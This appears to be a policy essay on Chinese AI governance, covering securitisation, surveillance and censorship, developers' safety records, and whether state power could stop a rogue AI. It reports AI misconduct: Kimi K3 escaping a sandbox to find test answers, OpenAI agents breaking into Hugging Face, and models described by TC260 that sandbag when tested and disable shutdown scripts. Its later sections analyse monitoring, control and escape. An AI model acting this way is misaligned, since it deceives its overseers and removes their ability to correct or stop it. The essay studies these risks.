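None of the six risks involves an AI system acting against its makers. Chen comes closest when he discusses "lobster" agents, open-source programs that became very popular in China in early 2026, but his concern is that outsiders can take over the devices running these agents. He also warns that officials may not know whom to blame for automated decisions.

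Chinese officials discussed loss of control publicly. In July, according to China News Service, Xi told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control and that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. The day after Chen's article appeared, the CAC issued a new version of its AI governance framework, which is guidance rather than law. Martin reports that it concentrates on agents and robots and names loss of control as a core risk. A CAC official had already presented a separate list of five AI risks on 1 September, and 界面 tagged its report, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), with "agents" and "loss of control".

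The most likely reason for the omission is that the MSS's job is to catch spies and subversives, and an AI agent that ignores its instructions may have no foreign sponsor. The ministry's earlier warnings fit this explanation. In 2023 it listed data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation among the dangers of AI (Cai, *South China Morning Post*). Chen's own article that year named much the same dangers and added AI-driven "cognitive warfare" (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*). In 2025 he called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). An essay he published in April 2026 sorted threats to the country into six kinds, nearly all of which involve a human enemy: subversion, coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology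 contest (Trivium China, 2026, *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape*).

Chen's proposed measures are broader than his list of risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, more research on chips and software, and laws covering AI from research to use. He also proposes a supervision platform that would monitor AI risks and give early warning. The platform could watch for agents that exceed their permissions, but only if its designers planned for that danger. If they worked from Chen's six risks, they would probably build it to detect rumours, intrusions and leaks.

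### Turning AI into a security matter

Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state. If the audience accepts this, the issue gains priority, and officials can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Governments often also create new agencies to deal with the issue, or give existing ones new powers.

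The theory needs some adjustment for China. In a democracy the audience is mainly voters and legislators, and researchers can check whether they were persuaded. Chen has to persuade other officials, above all Xi, and outsiders can judge his success only from what the state does next. He starts with an advantage, because Xi's "overall national security" doctrine of 2014 already extends security to many parts of life. Chen wrote a long exposition of the doctrine for its tenth anniversary, which the American research centre CSIS translated. csloh, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates, lists him among the "securitisers" and says his ministry takes the idea "to an extreme", citing its warning that scanning apps could endanger the state.

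The leadership had put online speech in this category long before Chen's article. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that Xi complained of "online chaos", told officials to find the weak links in their control, and said that AI and big data bring both new risks and new opportunities. Chen lists only the risks, but South China Morning Post's *China needs to ‘proactively defend’ against spies, state security minister says* reports that in 2023 he too urged using AI against threats.

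European Values also claims that "AI safety" in China means protecting the regime rather than users. This is too strong. The national standard for chatbots covers discrimination, copyright and medical errors as well as subversion, and losing control of AI would endanger everyone. But officials do seem to protect the regime first when they have to choose.

The economic agencies have so far not lost influence to the security agencies, which suggests that AI as a whole has not become a security matter. Legal Daily reported that the State Council's legislative plan, published on 11 May, called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. That was four months before Chen asked for new laws. Under the national legislature's plan, published the same day, legislators would take up the bill only as circumstances allowed.

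On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, China's planning commission, said that China was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. According to 凤凰网, Wang told developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods and sandboxes where companies could experiment under looser rules. The NDRC would be unlikely to emphasize such concessions if it saw AI mainly as a threat.

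China has gone much further in treating some parts of AI as national security matters. Security reviewers undid the sale of Manus, and after the Americans restricted Mythos, Chinese officials discussed making leaks of model technology a national security offence. China has moved more slowly on loss of control. Xi has named the risk and the CAC has included it in guidance, but no agency has it as its main job.

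Making loss of control over AI a security matter would give officials a career reason to care about the problem, which they mostly lack now. But it would also bring secrecy, which would make it harder for engineers to learn from other people's failures, as they partly do now by reading about them. Security investigators are trained to find enemies, so if an AI agent deletes its logs without being told to, they may spend a long time looking for a person who ordered it.

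### Protest and the market for facial recognition

The best measurements of AI as an instrument of rule concern facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and a colleague (2023) asked whether facial recognition and the regime strengthen each other. They took reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news stories. They matched these by place and date with almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and identified which contracts were for facial recognition.

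Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which the software needs.

The economists also tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. A simple comparison between cities would mislead, because a city that buys cameras in expectation of trouble may have more protests than its neighbours even if the cameras prevent some. They therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but has nothing to do with local politics. Weather that usually brings people out led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had not.

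This is good evidence that something in the heavily equipped places discouraged protest, but weaker evidence that the software did, because a government that buys facial recognition may also hire officers or threaten organisers. The economists tried to rule out some alternatives, such as differences in wealth, but acknowledge that they could not estimate the effect on unrest directly. News reports also miss many protests in China, and if censorship is stricter where surveillance is heavier, some of the decline may be in reporting rather than in protests.

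The companies benefited too. After winning a contract for facial recognition, a firm produced about 49 percent more software products over the next two years than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Unrest thus led to police orders, which helped build an industry that could sell the police better tools. The study covers image recognition before 2020, when the police were an unusually important customer. Companies that make large language models have hundreds of millions of ordinary users and depend much less on the police.

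In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell his opponents from everyone else has to buy general goodwill, for instance with schools and clinics. Some of that money goes to people who would never have rebelled. Once surveillance identifies the real opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this with a police digitisation programme that reached Chinese counties at different times. He compared changes in the counties that had received it with changes in those still waiting. He found that surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, and reduced the provision of public goods. His method assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the programme, which is doubtful if officials first equipped the counties that worried them most.

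The rise in security spending is some evidence that technology does not make policing cheaper. Part of the increase presumably paid for the equipment. But a system that finds more suspects also makes more work for the police who question and arrest them, at least until machines can do that too.

### Language models at the police station

China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025). They produce far more footage than officers can watch. Language models help because an officer can type a request in ordinary words. Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the models let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie, or for a car that has behaved oddly in the past week. The models can also suggest where to send patrols and how many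 officers an incident needs.

Police forces are also linking their data. Cities bought their systems from different suppliers, and many could not exchange information. Two groups of neighbouring provinces and cities, one around Beijing and one around Shanghai, now share their data. Together they have about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population.

In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one AI "superagent" coordinates other agents that carry out decisions, and chose the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang to try it first. Weber imagines how the police could use such a system after a protest. It would identify the participants, bar them from public transport for two days and send their friends messages warning them to keep away. No Chinese city is known to have done this, and in the two trial cities people still set the goals and approve the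 crucial decisions. Also in March 2025, police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, but Chinese police robots are allowed only to identify suspicious behaviour, not to arrest anyone.

Other evidence comes from material that officials did not mean to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned ChatGPT accounts that were apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help planning a tool to scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for comparing Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. These requests are firm evidence that somebody hoped to build such systems, but not that anyone did.

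Censors are further along in using AI. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (Rollet, 2025) describes an unsecured database of 133,000 examples for a language model to judge, including complaints about rural poverty and about police who extort money from businesses. Nobody has established who built it. King and colleagues (2013) found that human censors left most such complaints alone. If the database is typical, officials may now be looking for a wider range of content because automation reduces the work involved.

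Baidu sells such tools openly. In September 2026 the head of its AI moderation business told People's Daily Online that keyword lists, small models and human checking adapt too slowly and handle text and images separately. The company says its newer system analyses text and images together and infers what the writer meant, and that this is automating a labour-intensive business. Baidu has a commercial interest in saying so, but its account of what keyword lists miss matches what researchers found on Chinese websites.

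### Replacing the people the Party relies on

In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and other officers carried out the order. Every ruler who depends on people risks such refusals. The simplest argument that automation would strengthen the Party is that drones and filters could replace soldiers who might sympathise with a crowd and censors who might quietly stop deleting posts, as Liu Lipeng did at Weibo.

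Weber adds that local officials may distort their reports to protect their careers, so camera data sent straight to Beijing should give the leaders a more accurate picture. Automation might also save local governments money.

Minxin Pei doubts that machines can take over policing, since he thinks the system could not function without its millions of informants. Weber accepts that this was true of the equipment installed so far, which could watch people and stop them from buying train tickets but could not visit them at home. He expects drones, driverless cars and robots to change that. Pei has the better evidence about the present. Weber's forecast depends on robots being able to enter a flat and deal with a frightened family, which they could not do in 2025.

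Even if AI becomes good enough, it may still mislead the leaders. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that machine learning can deepen an autocrat's ignorance, because it learns from data that his own rule has distorted and then seems to confirm what he already believed. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts similarly argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the more a government represses, the less its models can learn about what people think.

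Both arguments apply better to opinions than to crowds. A camera can count the people in a square even if they are frightened, but it may not help much in predicting what they will do next. Weber gives the example of students in Henan province who in 2024 began cycling at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for dumplings, many of them carrying the national flag. Tens of thousands joined in. The authorities had watched the rides with cameras and drones for weeks, but the scale still shocked them.

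The protests of November 2022 support both sides. They spread through cities full of cameras, which counts against the technology. But officials in Shanghai waited for orders from Beijing, and a system with authority to close streets by itself would have acted without them. It is less clear whether this would have helped the Party, since closing the wrong streets could have brought out more people.

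Automation also makes the Party dependent on suppliers. If many cities ran their policing on one company's model, a faulty update could disrupt policing in all of them at once, and the few engineers who understood the model would have the kind of power that the Party avoids giving to any one security agency. The older, incompatible systems were inefficient, but a fault in one did not spread to the others. Large stores of data are also a target for theft. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered records on about a billion people, apparently taken from the Shanghai police.

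Officials can still punish the engineers, who live in China and have families there. To that extent, automation moves human control from informants and police on the street to engineers at the supplier. But the engineers may know less about individual cases. An informant knows the neighbour she reports on, and a policeman who thinks a report is malicious can ignore it. An engineer may know how accurate a system is on average without knowing why it picked out a particular person. Weber worries that the police, too, may come to trust a system they do not understand. He also mentions that security AI might lie or disable its own oversight, though he gives no case of this in Chinese policing.

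Surveillance also poses a subtler political risk to the Party. The Party has long let people complain about local officials, which protects the leaders in Beijing from blame. Weber suggests that if everyone knows Beijing can see every street directly, people will ask why it does nothing about their grievances.

There is better evidence that surveillance technology has strengthened the regime than that it has weakened it. Xu's study and the one by Beraja and colleagues both measured effects across many places, while the argument that the technology has created a new weakness relies mostly on reasoning and a few episodes. But both studies examined technology that helped police officers do their jobs, so they are little guide to what would happen if technology replaced the officers.

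Chinese police describe the present arrangement as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". A department could keep to this maxim on paper long after it had stopped being true. If a superagent proposed 10,000 travel restrictions in a day, and five officers working eight hours each had to approve them, they would have about 14 seconds for each one. The officers would still be answerable for every restriction, but they could do little except agree.

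## How well these accounts predict what AI developers do

AI developers answer to the same state as the officials and censors whom scholars of Chinese politics have studied, but other things also influence what they do. They face competitors, have too few advanced chips and can copy American companies, and some founders have strong beliefs about AI. The five predictions drawn from the scholars' work therefore gain little support when developers behave as predicted, unless these other influences would not have led to the same behavior.

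| Prediction | Main rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers follow rules most closely where breaches are visible and a named person is punished | Customers notice bad answers but not skipped tests | Supported |
| They do less about hazards the Party has not called a security matter | They copy American labs and have few chips to spare | Mixed |
| They restrict their Chinese service more than their foreign one | Censors had already cleaned the Chinese training text | Mixed |
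| They lose freedom to publish models that the state treats as security assets | Competition and founders' beliefs keep models open | Failed so far |
| Human sign-off survives where automation would be cheaper | Software still makes mistakes that people catch | Mixed |

### Rules that outsiders can check

Chinese models refuse far more political questions than American ones. Refusals annoy customers, so competition would push developers to answer more, as would copying American labs. Fear of punishment therefore explains the refusals better than either.

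Internal testing is much harder to observe than a refusal, because outsiders depend on what companies disclose about testing their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The best comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026.

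| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D- | D+ | C- | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | C- | F | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | D- | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.33 |

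All three Chinese companies did better on current harms than on risk assessment. Among the American companies, only Anthropic did, and by a small margin. The panel judged current harms largely by public safety benchmarks and known incidents, while risk assessment concerns how companies test their own models. One would expect these results if Chinese developers put their effort where officials can see it.

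The comparison has weaknesses, though. Lawsuits over users' suicides lowered OpenAI's and Google's grades for current harms. The panel could grade only what it saw, so a company that tested thoroughly but told only its regulator would still get an F. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance organised under the guidance of the industry ministry, MIIT. They publicly promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and be more open, according to the entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

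*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with commitments that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. Some of the wording is identical, but the Seoul commitments centre on setting limits for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do if a model crosses them. The Chinese commitments put much less weight on such limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign in Seoul.

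The companies seem to have kept the promises that were easiest to keep. The institute's reviewers credited Zhipu and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams, but found no published safety framework at either company or at DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had earlier listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly in place, so whether Zhipu has one may depend on what counts as a framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it calls compliance elsewhere patchy too.

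In July 2025 a network of Chinese AI safety institutions relaunched the December commitments in a slightly expanded form. DeepSeek was missing from this round but may not have lost interest, since it had apparently just disclosed how it was carrying out the original version. The text published by Secrss, a Chinese security website, calls the commitments "industry self-regulation", although a think tank under MIIT leads them.

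Because the commitments are voluntary, the prediction implies that companies will comply weakly. A stricter test would need a binding rule on internal testing, but outsiders could not see whether companies followed it. Customers cannot see internal testing either, so competition alone might explain why companies neglect it. The political refusals, which competition cannot explain, are the main evidence for the prediction.

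Chinese officials have no reason to enforce American companies' rules against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two months later, two committees of the House of Representatives said in a joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers.

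Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do distil their own models, but this defence does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts, because a company that opens false accounts to distil a competitor's model is breaking the competitor's terms. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

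If the accusations are true, the companies secretly broke rules that nobody in China would punish them for breaking, which fits the prediction. But this is almost no evidence for the prediction, because a shortage of chips explains the same behaviour at least as well. Distillation, or learning from a stronger model's answers, saves computing power.

### Hazards the Party has not named

These accounts predict that companies' work on loss of control grew mainly after officials named the danger. Some Chinese developers were aiming for highly autonomous AI well before then. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met investors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026, and a 42-page transcript, produced by speech recognition software and edited by an AI, began to circulate in July. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, could find neither the recording nor any confirmation from DeepSeek. But *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*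 (李 and 温, 2026) reports that a firm that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the meeting and said the contents were genuine. The transcript is thus fairly good evidence of what Liang thinks, but not of his exact words.

Liang described a series of stages leading to general AI, which could do whatever a person can. Models had learned to reason in steps the year before and were now becoming agents. Next they would have to keep learning from experience, as people do. After that he expected a gradual "singularity" in which models could develop more advanced models themselves, and robots would come last. In a collection of 52 of his remarks carried by 凤凰网, he says he wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek's own developers, because he considers this the fastest route to general AI. The rules on filing chatbots do not apply to a model that only a company's own developers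 use.

Other developers have similar aims. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) that Moonshot also describes general AI as its goal, and that other Chinese labs talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Of the main developers, only Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax have public shareholders and so would hold such calls. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect a slower route to general AI, through robots and experience of the physical world. Liang, by contrast, puts robots after self-improvement.

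These companies show little sign of preparing for the dangers of self-improving AI. The institute's panel gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced systems. It described leaving the matter entirely to the government as "complete passivity". But Meta, xAI and Mistral, which the Party does not oversee, also got an F.

There are other explanations for the lack of preparation. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can reuse American work on making AI safe. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried Americans. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with about a twentieth of the computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*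 (2026). A company that short of chips may not want to use many of them for safety tests. But xAI has plenty of chips and still scored below Zhipu, so poor safety work can happen without a chip shortage.

The timing of companies' work does not yet settle the matter. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months before the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, but signing required little of it. In its framework of September 2026, the CAC warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether this could exceed human control. A DeepSeek paper from around the same time, which Liang co-wrote, warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways. DeepSeek may have been responding to officials, or to an incident that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel stopped collecting evidence in June, too early to record any change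 that followed.

The security authorities named cyberattack as a danger of AI much earlier, so developers' conduct on hacking is a better test of these accounts. In August 2026 the American start-up Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, during a test of its hacking skills. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes similar cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), Kimi K3 probed the network settings, found that it could reach some outside websites, and looked up the answers on public sites such as GitHub, without attacking anything.

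Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails that other advanced models usually have. The firm had used the default sandbox in Inspect, software made by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute called the firm's claims about the sandbox "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users are supposed to configure it themselves. If Frontier Security's account is right, Kimi K3 will exploit a gap in its sandbox to finish a task, but that does not show that it could escape from a properly configured one.

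In October Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model scored 81 percent on one hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor, and would have scored 90.5 percent with the material. Removing the material therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but eliminated only about a sixth of its improvement over the older model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account unusually frank, but points out that it came in a launch post and that outsiders could not check the figures until Moonshot released the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

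Moonshot could have been responding to the Party, but copying American practice seems a slightly better explanation. The minister of state security had warned about AI hacking in September, and the draft export controls published eight days before the launch covered AI that finds software vulnerabilities. But American developers had already restricted models with such skills, and the sandbox story had embarrassed Moonshot in August. Removing the material also probably did not exempt the model from the draft controls, because AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, large enough to need a licence on size alone.

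Zhipu's conduct counts against the prediction. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committees also say that an American government standards agency rated it the most capable open model for hacking released up to then. Zhipu published the weights even though officials had been warning about cyberattacks for years. Perhaps the ministry worries about attacks on China rather than attacks by people elsewhere, but in that case calling a hazard a security matter does not make developers more careful about it in general.

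### Chinese users and foreign users

Testing whether developers treat foreigners differently requires comparing the Chinese and foreign services that the same developer runs itself. The available measurements mostly compare languages and hosting companies instead. Chinese models refuse more political questions in Chinese than in English, as predicted, but censored training text could account for part of that gap.

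Zhipu's filters are evidence against the prediction. Nearly all of its GLM model's refusals to discuss sensitive pictures disappeared on an American host, so the company could easily have removed them for English speakers. It apparently did not, since the researchers who tested its service had asked in English as well as Chinese. Perhaps Zhipu's managers, who live in China, see no point in taking the risk for foreign customers, or perhaps nobody at the company thought it worth maintaining two sets of filters.

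MiniMax would be a better test because it earns much of its revenue abroad and has more to lose by annoying foreign users. If its foreign apps were as restricted as its Chinese ones, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. If they were much freer, commercial pressure would explain the difference just as well as the Party's weaker reach abroad would, unless MiniMax loosened only the political restrictions that Chinese officials enforce at home.

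### Publishing the best models

China has begun to treat its best models as security assets, but developers have lost very little freedom to publish them. DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly completed the new export registration, and Moonshot announced its plan to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft export controls appeared.

The prediction has therefore failed so far. The draft would give open releases an automatic licence, but if officials tighten it, the prediction could still prove correct. The state can evidently value a model highly and still want everyone to have it, which Zhou Li'an's comparison with death sentences does not account for.

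Founders' beliefs and commercial interests explain developers' openness better. Liang told the investors that even DeepSeek's strongest model would be open, because openness was part of the company's purpose. He also explained why openness costs DeepSeek little. The company prices access so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold return. Outside companies running the same model have higher costs and cannot make money at that price, so customers have little reason to leave DeepSeek. If DeepSeek charged enough for a hundredfold return, he said, those companies could undercut it.

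Liang said that Zhipu, by contrast, publishes its models as if forced to. A competitor's opinion is weak evidence, but if he is right, the two companies publish their models for different reasons. Zhipu might then welcome a sudden licensing rule as an excuse to close its models, whereas Liang would have to give up something he says he cares about.

### Who signs

Checking AI services is not yet fully automated. Companies must still have people grade some of a model's answers, and they must name an employee responsible for the algorithm. Software such as Baidu's is replacing ordinary reviewers, but not the named employee.

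This pattern fits the idea that officials want someone to punish. It also fits a simpler explanation, because companies still advertise for people with political judgement, which suggests that the software is not yet good enough. A case where regulators kept reviewers whom software had clearly surpassed would favour the first explanation, but nobody has documented one.

The requirement looks less distinctive when compared with foreign practice. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer for its safety framework, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, though the institute's reviewers complained that OpenAI's leaders can overrule it. The Chinese requirement goes further because officials choose which employee the company must identify and can punish that employee directly. The filing records do not show whether the requirement makes anyone examine the model more carefully.

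### Closeness to the state

If political control works through ties to the state, companies with closer ties might behave differently. Zhipu appears to have the closest. It sells to state bodies, and the House committees accuse it of links with the army. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the committees found that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The subject of the visits is unknown. Zhipu and Alibaba have denied American allegations that they support the army.

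The committees' report warrants scepticism. Both chairmen are Republicans who want Washington to restrict Chinese models, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announces the findings under a headline about China getting American companies "Addicted to Chinese AI Models". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the findings rest partly on classified briefings, which readers cannot check. The public procurement records that the committees cite are better evidence. They show that the army sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for a command system.

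But an army can use an open model without the developer's help or knowledge. The same report criticises Airbnb and DoorDash for using Chinese open models, and nobody infers that those companies have special ties to the developers. The army has also tried Kimi and MiniMax models on its isolated networks. Visits to a headquarters are stronger evidence of a relationship than the use of an open model.

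DeepSeek is at the other end of the range, since Liang funded it himself at first and still controls it. It has the lowest safety score of the three Chinese companies the panel graded. Zhipu was the most open with the panel, which credited it with some safety research of its own. Its ties to the state may explain this openness, but it also has public shareholders and sells to large organisations, whose questions about safety it has to answer. Alibaba, a much larger private business, got practically the same score as Zhipu.

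Being open about safety is also different from being careful. Zhipu disclosed more than DeepSeek, yet released a model with exceptional hacking skills. The company that publicly reduced such skills was Moonshot, in which government bodies hold stakes only through investment funds. The panel did not grade Moonshot or MiniMax, so neither can be compared with Zhipu on a common scale. On this evidence, a company's closeness to the state would not help much in predicting what it will do about a dangerous model.

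### Why the verdicts are weak

The panel graded only three Chinese companies, so they would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six even if ties to the state had no effect. Adding Moonshot and MiniMax would help only if someone graded them by the same method. The seven main developers are too few to separate the effects of ownership, size, chips and founders' beliefs.

Some of the predictions were also easier to get right. Scholars developed their accounts after watching decades of censorship and campaigns, and researchers had measured how Chinese chatbots handle politics before anyone applied those accounts to AI developers. The first prediction is therefore supported partly because the accounts describe facts that were already known. The predictions about publishing and loss of control were riskier, because much of the relevant evidence had yet to appear when Chinese officials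 took up those subjects. One of them has failed so far, and the results for the other are mixed.

Several of these verdicts could be wrong if officials gave secret instructions. They may have discouraged some releases, or asked Moonshot to remove the hacking material. Observers could also mistake a commercial decision for a government order, since a company that wants to close a model for profit may let people believe that Beijing insisted.

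Even complete records of what companies do would not show why they do it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulations require, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. The institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) explains that under the generative AI rules, a company that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, fix the fault and inform the authorities. A company would file the same report whether it cared about safety or feared a fine. Its motives would show only where no rule applies, for example in how it tests the models that it keeps for its own engineers, and outsiders rarely learn anything about those models.

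## Whether political control would stop an AI system that escapes control

Many people in China seem to think the state could cope if a model that a Chinese company reserves for its own engineers began doing things nobody had asked for and evaded their attempts to stop it. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that the fear of losing control is seen in China as a purely American problem.

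One argument for this confidence is that a state able to cut networks and detain those responsible need not fear a rogue AI. The Chinese state has done both on a scale few others could match. After the riots of July 2009, it cut almost all of Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, off from the internet for about ten months. A government willing to do that would hardly hesitate to shut down one company's data centre.

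Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, so the argument doesn't have to cover that worst case for now. But a company can lose control of some of its agents well before AI reaches that point, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What has to go right

The state can stop an AI system that has escaped control only if somebody notices what it is doing and tells a person with the power to act. The system must also be running on machines the state can reach, and it must spread more slowly than officials respond. Officials can detain those responsible only if they can trace the fault to a person.

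It is hard to notice that an AI system has escaped control because capable models sometimes behave differently when observed. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes models that recognised a test and then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Others, told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. The Party's informants and censors have no particular skill at spotting such behaviour. An American start-up, not a Chinese regulator, disclosed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its sandbox.

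Engineers who notice that an AI system has escaped control may keep quiet for much the same reason that officials hide bad news, which is that they expect to be blamed for it. Outside critics cannot easily make up for this. Lawfare says public criticism of state surveillance has become rarer because of reprisals, such as those against Lao Dongyan, a law professor whom state media attacked. A software fault is a less sensitive subject than surveillance, and since Xi has named loss of control as a danger, an engineer who reports a case can say he is following Xi's instructions, though he would still have to explain why he gave the agent so much access.

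The threat of detention makes people careful before a system escapes, but it cannot stop a program that is already running. TC260 concedes that the opacity of deep learning makes errors hard to trace or blame on anyone, so investigators may find that nobody broke a rule. Detaining the engineers could make the system harder to stop, because they know how to switch it off.

The state's power also ends roughly at the border. Officials can order a carrier or data centre in China to disconnect a machine, but they have no such power over a server in Germany. If the model is open, its developer cannot repair every copy either, as TC260 acknowledges.

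Speed may be the hardest condition to meet. Regulators halted Ant's share sale ten days after Jack Ma's speech, which was very fast for a regulator, but a model with a trillion parameters can be copied out over a fast link in under fifteen minutes.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of the four conditions for stopping the agent held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. In practice the conditions probably tend to hold together, since a company that keeps good logs will notice a problem sooner and can tell officials where to look. The state would then handle accidents fairly well at careful companies but badly at careless ones, where accidents are more likely.

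### Controlling people, answers and systems

The argument conflates several abilities that the Party has to very different degrees. The Party has strong control over people and fairly strong control over what chatbots say. Controlling an AI system itself means knowing what it is doing, limiting what it can access and being able to stop it even when it resists.

The Party's power over people helps stop an AI system that escapes control only if those people have the right tools. A website editor can delete a post because the post cannot disable the delete button. An engineer supervising an AI agent also needs tools that the agent cannot interfere with, such as an off switch on a separate machine and logs it cannot edit.

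In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines cover the right subjects, but a developer could meet a requirement to "improve" by doing very little.

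Cutting a network is also a way of controlling a system, though a crude one, because it stops everything else on the network too.

### An agent that copies itself abroad

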